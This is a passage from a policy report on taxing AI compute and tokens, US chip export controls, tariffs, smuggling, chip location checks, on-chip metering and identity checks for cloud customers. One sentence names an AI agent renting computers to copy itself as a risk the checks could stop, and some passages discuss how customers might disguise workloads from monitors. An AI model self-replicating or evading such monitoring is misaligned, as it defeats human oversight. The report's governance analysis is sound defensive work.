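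The staff propose this treatment for operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and for data centres that do most of their work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Wyden's plan would also end several federal tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs. He published draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

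Greg Casar's bill goes furthest towards the point of use. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives would tax AI companies on tokens or on revenue, whichever gives the larger amount. The bill-tracking service PolicyRisk lists the starting rates as 2% of the market value of the tokens that a company processes and 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. If V is the value of the tokens and R the receipts, the company owes the larger of

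0.02 V and 0.03 R.

The token calculation therefore applies only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company receives for them. A company that sells $1 billion worth of tokens at full price owes $30 million, based on its receipts. If it gives most of them away and receives only $200 million, it owes $20 million, based on the tokens' value. The levy would be a revenue tax for ordinary paid services, and the token calculation would mainly apply to services that are free or very cheap.

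Casar gave a related reason for the double test in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted. Companies could try to reduce a pure token tax by redefining a token, and the revenue test removes most of the benefit.

The rates would rise with U-4, an official US unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. They would stay at 2% and 3% while U-4 was at or below 5%. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the revenue would pay for a public jobs programme that could grow as more people needed work. But U-4 rises whatever the cause of unemployment, so the tax on AI would also go up in a recession that began with a banking crisis.

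### Where the bills stand

All three remain proposals after the November 2026 elections. Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, went to two House committees in early August, and Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, went to three committees a week later (LegiScan, *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, 2026). Wyden's plan is a discussion draft. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

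Congress can pass taxes through *budget reconciliation*, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes usually necessary to end debate. Provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget generally don't qualify, so a levy on data centres could pass with less support than a law requiring AI companies to check their customers or log their requests.

### Taxing operations or taxing tokens

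None of the three bills would tax computation directly, which would require a government to choose a unit. It could tax chip-hours, which are fairly easy to count, but a new chip may do many times as much work in an hour as an old one. Operators would then pay less tax per answer by replacing their chips sooner.

A tax on FLOP would treat fast and slow chips alike, but chips don't come with a sealed FLOP meter. An auditor would probably start from

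FLOP = number of chips × maximum speed × running time × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the work actually achieves. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 10²⁴ operations. An outsider could check the number of chips and perhaps the running time. The operator knows the utilisation best. If it reported 30% instead of 40%, its tax would fall by a quarter. The law would also have to say how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, because chips perform less precise operations faster.

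Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, and they would consider using both. They favour a token tax mainly because, in the case described earlier, better software halves the FLOP tax due but leaves the token tax unchanged. They also favour it because governments could set different rates for different models.

That argument works for a fixed charge per token, but their proposal is a percentage of the price. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is 10%, or $1. If the software improvement halves the company's costs and competition forces it to halve its price, the tax falls to 50 cents, just as a FLOP tax would. The token tax stays constant only if the company keeps the saving as profit.

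Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in taxing only final consumption, so business customers are exempt. This exemption causes a larger problem because it covers the tokens most likely to replace paid work, which are those employers buy for customer service, programming or accounting. A tax on consumers' tokens could raise money for displaced workers, but it would do little to influence whether employers use people or AI.

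Casar's bill makes the opposite choice. According to OnLabor, the reasoning is that companies pay payroll tax on their employees and can deduct what they spend on AI. They can also deduct wages, so the difference for the employer is the payroll tax, which is 7.65% on most US wages. A tax of 2% or 3% on AI services would close only part of that gap. It would also fall on AI that helps employees do their jobs, since a general tax on AI sales can't separate this from AI that replaces them.

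### Auditing tokens

AI companies already count tokens for billing, as Casar notes in The American Prospect, but a tax authority needs a way to check the count. Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage process in which the cloud provider that runs the model checks the count.

The cloud provider would begin by comparing the AI company's reported token counts with its own records, without seeing inside the model. Cloud providers already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. Counting tokens from outside is much harder because the same text can correspond to several valid token counts, a company might run a cheaper model than the one it reports, and reasoning tokens may never appear in the answer. Researchers have suggested digital watermarks and secure hardware that records the count during inference, but Irwin and colleagues describe reliable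 outside checks as an unsolved problem.

If that check failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average token use for its type of model. The idea comes from Norway's *norm taxes*, which the paper presents as a way to deal with companies that understate what they owe. A standard rate removes the need for an exact token count, but the authority still has to verify which model the company used and keep its averages up to date. New models appear often and their token use varies widely by task, so a rate could be wrong within months, which leaves this stage unsolved too.

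The last stage is an inspection in which the company must show outside auditors how it produces and counts tokens. Irwin and colleagues consider only this stage of the three workable today, but they would keep it as a last resort because companies will object to revealing trade secrets. For now, a token tax that depended on exact counts would require the most intrusive audit from the start.

The plan also relies on the cloud provider being independent of the taxpayer. Google, for example, runs its own models on its own computers, so the checker and the taxpayer are the same company. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company in both roles, but the government would then have only one set of records.

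A percentage tax avoids much of this work. For ordinary sales, the auditor can compare the AI company's accounts with its customers' invoices, as with any sales tax, without counting tokens. Token counts matter when nobody paid for the tokens, when a company bundles AI with other products at one price, or when the tax is a fixed amount per token.

### Why a fixed charge hits cheap models hardest

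The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Its effect depends on the price of the model. At the full 50 cents, these are the results for three invented prices:

| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge of 50 cents | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2% | $2.50 |
| $5 | 10% | $0.50 |
| $0.50 | 100% | $0.05 |

The charge would hardly affect buyers of the most expensive model but would double the price of the cheapest. Cheap models usually need less computing per token, so the charge would be highest, relative to price, on the models that use the least electricity. It would also grow relative to price as prices fell, so a charge equal to 10% of today's price would equal 20% if the price halved.

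Cheap models are often the easiest to replace with an open-weight model on a company's own computers. A customer who pays $25 per million tokens for abilities that no open-weight model has will probably tolerate a 2% tax, but one who pays 50 cents for simple translation has much more reason to leave. A fixed charge per token adds proportionally more to a low price, so it encourages avoidance most where avoidance is easiest. A percentage tax at least raises every price by the same proportion.

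Neither form treats all languages equally, because some need more tokens for the same sentence. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different languages. That is fairer, but auditors would have to know the language of the requests, which is a small step from counting tokens towards inspecting their content.

### Computing outside the tax

The four tax bases miss different kinds of activity. The entries for receipts and tokens follow the proposals of Wyden and Casar, except for the token location rule, which comes from Irwin and colleagues.

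| Tax base | Servers move abroad | Customer runs its own model | Computing for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Untaxed | Taxed at sites of about 1 MW or more | Taxed |
| FLOP or chip-hours | Untaxed | Taxed if the authority knows about the chips | Taxed |
| Data-centre receipts | Undecided | Small company IT exempt | Taxed on calculated receipts at large companies |
| Tokens or AI revenue | Taxed where the customer is billed | Taxed if the model reduces workforce costs | Partly covered by market values and related-company rules |

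A tax on electricity or chips applies where the computers are, which gives companies an incentive to run inference in another country. They can often do so, because requests and answers travel over a network and customers may never notice where the servers are. A point-of-sale token tax removes this incentive, since the customer's country collects the tax wherever the servers are. However, it is difficult to collect the tax from a foreign company that has no office or property in the customer's country.

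Smaller countries may also face pressure not to tax tokens. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries with *digital services taxes*, which fall on the revenue of large online companies. They suggest that a group of countries could adopt a token tax together, with the European Union's market size as an advantage. Wyden's staff have not settled how to treat foreign data centres, but they say that services provided to US customers from data centres in space would be taxable.

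A normal token tax raises nothing from a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the company buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a core weakness of their plan and suggest research into chip registries and hardware monitoring. An electricity tax covers such a company if its servers fill a large enough facility, and it can be applied without knowing what software the company runs. Neither tax covers a model run on a few servers in an office.

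The most valuable exception is internal use, such as when an AI company uses its models to write its own software. The company may process enormous numbers of tokens without selling any of them. A tax on market value requires a price for those tokens, and the company's public price may be a poor guide when no outside customer buys on the same scale. Wyden's method starts from costs, which are easier to document, but the government would still have to set the profit margin. An electricity tax doesn't require valuing the tokens.

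### Who pays, and who moves

The law decides who sends the money to the government, but prices decide who bears the cost. In a competitive market, the share of a small tax that buyers pay is roughly

εₛ / (εₛ + ε_d),

where εₛ measures how strongly supply responds to price and ε_d measures the same for demand. When chips are scarce, providers can't add much capacity at any price. If εₛ is 0.2 and ε_d is 0.8, customers pay 20% of the tax and providers absorb the rest. Once providers can build freely, εₛ might rise to 4 and the customers' share to 83%. A levy introduced during a shortage might therefore look like a tax on AI companies and turn into a tax on their customers a few years later.

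A state tax works differently because customers can buy similar services from another state. Virginia's operators may be unable to raise their prices, so at first they bear the cost. In the longer run they can build elsewhere, which shifts some of the burden to people who can't move, such as local landowners and construction firms. In a building that several companies share, whoever holds the utility account owes the tax, and Donnellan advises operators to check whether their contracts let them pass it on to tenants.

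Virginia's tax is too new to have had a clear effect on construction. The market-data firm DC Byte, in *What New Taxes Mean for Virginia’s Data Center Market*, expects the state to remain the leading market despite the higher cost, because its network connections, customers and experienced contractors are hard to reproduce. It thinks ending the equipment exemption would have been far more disruptive than the tax. One large project near the Manassas battlefield lost a developer in 2026, but TaxProf Blog attributes that to local opposition and a fault in the rezoning process.

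Other governments are raising electricity taxes on data centres, which reduces the gain from moving. Sweden and Norway have ended reduced rates for the industry, and Finland planned to move data centres to its general rate in July 2026, according to Donnellan. Ending a discount has a similar effect on an operator's electricity bill to the special charge Virginia created.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that a compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract developers facing resistance in the United States. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports a similar warning from the Tax Foundation about plans to end the immediate deduction of equipment costs. She also quotes Scott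 Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who fears that blocking data centres would move the business overseas but predicts that companies would build them even without subsidies.

If a 1.1-cent tax adds less than 1% to the cost of renting a chip, differences in power supply, permits and construction time will often outweigh it, but they would be less likely to outweigh a 20% tax on compute. ITIF's argument is therefore much stronger against a levy high enough to slow AI than against one like Virginia's, which mainly raises money.

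ITIF also argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive for American companies and so hold back productivity. This partly conflicts with the prediction that computing will move abroad. If customers can buy the same service from untaxed foreign servers, a tax on US data centres may reduce investment in the country but won't raise the price of AI much. A token tax at the point of sale raises the customer's price, and companies can't avoid it by moving their servers. A levy can cause some of both problems, but the loss of investment is worst under a data centre tax and the price rise is worst under a token tax.

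### Does the government need a new tax base?

Supporters of AI taxes see governments' heavy dependence on taxing work as the strongest reason to accept these drawbacks. Ramzanali, drawing on Korinek and Lockwood, notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of computers and software, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy because the law taxes capital more lightly than labour.

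Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from earlier work by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε reflects how far the taxable labour base shrinks in response to taxation. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of the economy when capital's share is 40%. It falls to 18% when the share is 80%, and to zero as the share approaches 100%. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption, including consumers' use of AI, while people still do most of the consuming.

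ITIF doubts that any such shift has begun. It argues that the share of US income lost by labour has gone mostly to housing and self-employment, and that the share going to machines and software has not increased. It puts labour's share at about 57% and calculates that tax revenue would decline only if this fell by five percentage points in a single year. The average fall over the past 73 years was about 0.1% a year.

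ITIF's calculation concerns revenue in dollars, while Korinek and Lockwood's formula concerns revenue as a share of the economy. Labour's share could fall slowly for twenty years without revenue dropping in dollars, but the government would still end up with a smaller share of a larger economy. That would matter if the cost of pensions and health care grew as fast as the economy. ITIF's historical evidence is a good reason not to assume rapid change, but it can't show whether AI will depart from the historical pattern.

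Even if the shift comes, governments could tax the resulting profits instead of AI inputs. The Tax Foundation favours this approach, which doesn't penalise a company for using more computing. But according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Taxes on electricity, receipts or tokens would raise money from AI companies while they are still making losses, which could push a weaker company out of business.

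## Controls on the sale of AI chips

A *chip control* is a rule on who may buy, import, export or hold AI chips. It can keep chips from a particular buyer at any price, whereas a tax on chips or electricity leaves them available to anyone who can pay. The United States has the most developed system, a set of export licences that mainly concern China.

### How a chip control works

A performance limit separates restricted chips from ordinary ones. US regulators use *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly

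TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so its TPP for those is about the same. The formula therefore offers a way to count operations of different precision, which is one difficulty of a FLOP tax.

A limit on only one measure of a chip's performance gives designers a reason to build a chip that falls just below it. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet US limits on sales to China, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Regulators can respond by limiting several features at once. A US rule of January 2026 limits both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, which is especially important for inference.

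A company that wants to export a restricted chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for a licence. Some applications face a *presumption of denial*, which means officials normally refuse them, while others are reviewed case by case. The exporter has to identify the buyer and its owners, and officials can check later that the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

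Controls on chip sales are practical because few companies make the chips, so regulators can stop a restricted design at the factory by supervising only those companies. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow US rules in Taiwan. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has US approval or the factory can show otherwise.

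The number of companies involved grows quickly after a chip is sold. It may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a data-centre operator in three different countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls rely on the assumption that governments can verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through other countries. The controls provide neither ability. They also can't stop a buyer from combining many slower chips that fall below the limit.

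In May 2025 Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts this with his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026, when he said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips and that a vast supply chain had "sources of leakages". Weight does little to prevent diversion if a system travels as ordinary freight to a buyer who then passes it on.

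### The US rules in December 2026

The United States introduced its controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision about three months later.

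The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

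The exporter has to certify that its sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them. It can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from using the chips remotely.

An independent US laboratory must also test samples from every shipment and confirm that the chips match the application. The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the sale, so officials don't have to rely only on the exporter's figures. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, so the paperwork is manageable even when one licence covers tens of thousands of chips.

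A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Sales to buyers with US headquarters don't need a licence, but the exporter has to report them. The rule also covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and it formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters.

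The main rules now look like this:

| Destination or buyer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| China or Macau, chips up to about the H200's level | Case-by-case review for exports from the US, with a volume cap and laboratory test |
| China or Macau, faster chips | Presumption of denial |
| Company from an arms-embargoed country, buying for a site elsewhere | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer has US headquarters |
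| Data centre in the United States | No export licence |

### When a ban becomes a price

A separate tariff gives the US government a share of the licensed sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the laboratory test must take place in the United States, so the chips enter the country before going to China. The US President's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes a 25% duty on certain advanced chips when they arrive. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses.

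Importers can normally reclaim some duties when they export the goods again, but the proclamation rules this out for the chip tariff. On a $30,000 chip, an importer who intends to send it to China pays $7,500, and one who intends to install it in Virginia pays nothing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, although White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

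The duty changes a Chinese buyer's choice between licensed and smuggled chips. Let P be the value of the chip, k the cost of a licence and its delays per chip, and m the extra amount a smuggler charges. The licensed chip is cheaper when

0.25P + k < m.

If a chip is worth $30,000, the government charges $7,500 for a legal sale, licensing costs $500 and smugglers add $10,000, the buyer saves $2,000 by buying legally. Charging for legal sales can therefore take business away from smugglers, which a complete ban can't do. This only works for chips that the government is willing to license. The fastest chips can't be sold legally in China, so there is still a reward for smuggling them.

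A duty is also a poor way to control who gets the chips, since a military contractor and an online shop pay the same 25%. Under the January rule, licence reviewers have to distinguish between such buyers, while the volume cap limits the total. Weitzman's argument favours a limit of this kind when harm rises steeply past some point, although BIS tied the cap to US sales and not to an estimate of dangerous capacity.

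The government now gains revenue from each approved sale, which might make officials more willing to approve the next one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence records from December 2025 to May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the duty on 879,000 chips would be about $6.6 billion. Under a complete ban, the government would lose only the ordinary taxes on the exporter's profits by refusing a licence.

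The Chinese government has limited the trade more than the duty has. It restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. In July 2026 the head of BIS told a House committee that shipments had been "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had US approval for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

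Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty came to about $600 million. AsiaOne also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Sales of $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so at least one of these figures probably measures something else.

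The same tariff could become a large tax on AI in the United States if the government ended the domestic exemptions. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) found that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have been about $36 billion. For a $30,000 chip running constantly for four years, the duty equals 21 cents per hour, about 13 times Virginia's electricity tax on an H100.

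The Commerce Department had to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, noted in late August that the government still hadn't published the review. Customs officers can count and value chips at the border, but the exemptions depend on what the importer intends to do with them, so even this simple input tax relies partly on information about use.

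### How many chips get through

The largest recent estimate of diversion comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure used earlier for an H100 with cooling, this would be about a million chips, or fewer if many were newer models that use more power. AIAIAI.FYI gives neither a range nor a method, so the estimate is best read as an indication of scale. If it is roughly right, smuggling supplied China with about as many chips as the United States licensed in the six months to May 2026.

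Prosecutions account for much less. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a 2026 report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, this would be about 62,500 chips, or 6% of a million. A case this large suggests that much of the trade could run through a few large buyers, which are easier to investigate than thousands of small ones.

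A larger possible case involves the company Megaspeed. Johnson cites reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are examining the company. At the same assumed cost per chip, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips, but nobody has publicly established how many left their approved destinations.

### What the controls have achieved

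The effect on China's computing capacity is hard to measure. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026. A company that used all 10,000 for a single training run at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁶ FLOP in nearly ten months. The companies can also use other chips, including Chinese ones, so the H200s are only part of their capacity.

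The controls cover chips and the equipment for making them, including ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so they restrict both what China can buy and what it can produce. But nobody can observe how many chips Chinese manufacturers would have made without the controls. The small number of H200s in China at the end of 2026 is partly due to the Chinese government's decision to keep out chips that the US government had approved.

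Chinese companies offset some of the effect of the controls by using smuggled chips and renting others abroad. Less computing power also doesn't necessarily mean worse models, because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the fastest chips legally, but these figures don't show how much computing power China has lost as a result.

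The controls may also become less effective over time by encouraging the restricted country to build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this outcome, known as decoupling, among the risks of governing AI through hardware. Beijing's import limits reserve more of the Chinese market for domestic manufacturers, whose chips are not subject to US licensing.

### Checking where a chip is

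Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips with the export records. They don't have to examine every one. If 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who tries to find 300 chips chosen at random from the records has a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of noticing that at least one is gone. The calculation assumes that the operator can't prepare for the visit by bringing chips back.

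A chip could also report its own location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives puts an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × time / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom.

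The Chip Security Act would require a similar check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December, so the requirement is not yet law.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose how to track chips, so it doesn't guarantee that chips will report their locations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements from companies or location signals. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. A written statement from the buyer would add little to the present system, because the buyer has the most reason to hide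 a diversion.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because the 95% in the example above falls sharply if an operator knows the inspection date in advance. The requirement would also apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover chips already smuggled into China unless someone transferred them again and declared the transfer.

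The semiconductor industry disagrees about whether location checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, though they never put this in writing. Three companies that develop tracking technology wrote to Congress in support, arguing that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. Neither side is a neutral judge of feasibility, because these companies would profit from the requirement and chip makers would bear its cost.

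### Counting what a chip does

*On-chip metering* would record how many operations a chip performs. A fuller meter could also record memory use, power and the data passing between chips. This would provide the independent record of utilisation that a FLOP tax lacks, and regulators could also use it to check training runs near a compute threshold. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves.

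A meter could enforce a limit as well as record use. The chip would hold an allowance that shrinks with every operation, and it would stop when the allowance ran out. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and averages 40% of that, would use up an allowance of 5 × 10²⁰ operations in about two weeks. Its owner would then need a new authorisation. A smuggled chip would become useless within weeks unless its new owner could obtain an authorisation.

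Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. The cheapest uses counters already built into Nvidia's H100, which track operations, memory access and power. Engineers included them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could tamper with them, so Ansari considers them suitable mainly for cooperative companies.

Another design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off part of it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective casing would cover them all. The remaining design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but one successful attack defeats it, and engineers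 don't yet know how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari argues that a meter could be useful even if it can be broken, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections. This would work in countries that admit inspectors, but it would help less with smuggled chips, because inspectors would have to find the chips first. Sastry and colleagues discuss the cruder alternative of physically limiting the connections between chips so that buyers can't combine them into a large training cluster.

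None of the metering designs is ready for use. Ansari says metering still requires research and development, and cites an earlier finding that no functional prototype exists. The paper uses an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a full system, and that replacing enough older chips with metered ones would take another four years. If the work began in December 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

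That schedule is the main weakness of using metering to fix export controls. Metering depends on a few companies still making nearly all advanced chips in the 2030s, and Ansari warns that this concentration may end by the time the meters are ready. If Chinese manufacturers can supply competitive chips by then, buyers can avoid metering by choosing chips without it.

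## Identity checks on those who rent computing power

A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many each customer is using and can cut a customer off the same day, whereas an exporter loses control of a chip once it leaves the country. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government use this control by requiring cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks, an idea Microsoft had already put forward. Their scheme covers companies that rent out raw computing power, so AI companies that sell access to finished models would need separate checks.

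### How the scheme works

The full check applies only to customers who rent enough computing power to train one of the most powerful models. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models in 2023, and reviewing it regularly. Very few customers could afford that much, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

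A customer who expects to cross the threshold gives the provider its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors and board members. The provider also collects the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number of key staff and *beneficial owners*, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider checks these details against government registers. For riskier customers, banks carry out "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest that cloud companies may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide.

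The customer then describes in general terms what the computing is for and gives details of anyone it will sublet the chips to. After that, the provider counts the chip-hours the customer uses. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 each. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 10,000 such chips would trigger the 50% warning after about 145 days and the 80% warning after 231, and would reach the threshold after 289. If the provider hadn't verified the customer by then, it would end the customer's access.

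A provider that doesn't know how hard the chips are working can assume they run at full speed. The same customer then reaches the threshold after only 116 days, so any error can only make the check too early. The count can't prove that anyone trained a large model, because developers also run many experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much computing as its final training run.

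There should be few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. Anyone who wants thousands of chips at once also usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can check their identity before the work begins.

The provider reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include a US sanctions listing, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The provider also records the large requests it accepts and refuses. Egan and Heim add that the check could stop an AI agent from renting computers to copy itself, since the agent would have to pass as a legal entity.

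### What a provider can see from outside

The scheme doesn't require access to a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies, read the privacy policies of others, and found that providers already collect most of the information the scheme requires.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, network address | Identity | Often |
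| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Kind and amount of work | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | Exactly what the customer did | Providers don't normally collect it |

The most reliable records are those used for billing. They show how much computing power a customer bought but not what it was for, so the customer's stated purpose is the least reliable part of the scheme.

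A provider could ask customers to declare what they are running and use *workload classification* to check the declaration from the outside. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model that answers users' requests exchanges data with the internet constantly. The provider could follow up when these signals don't match the declaration.

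The best-known test used records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on these records distinguished AI workloads across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing, in some cases from power use alone. But in these studies the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of machines, so the jobs were probably more uniform than a cloud company's real workload.

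A 5% error rate can also produce mostly false flags when large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 500 other jobs, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. If the provider first excluded every customer without enough chips for a large run, and 100 jobs remained, the classifier would flag the same nine or ten runs and only four or five other jobs. This first step removes most of the false flags and requires only chip counts, which the provider can get from its billing records.

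None of these tests involved customers who were trying to hide what they were doing. Ansari rates classification as usable today when customers cooperate, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

### The law so far

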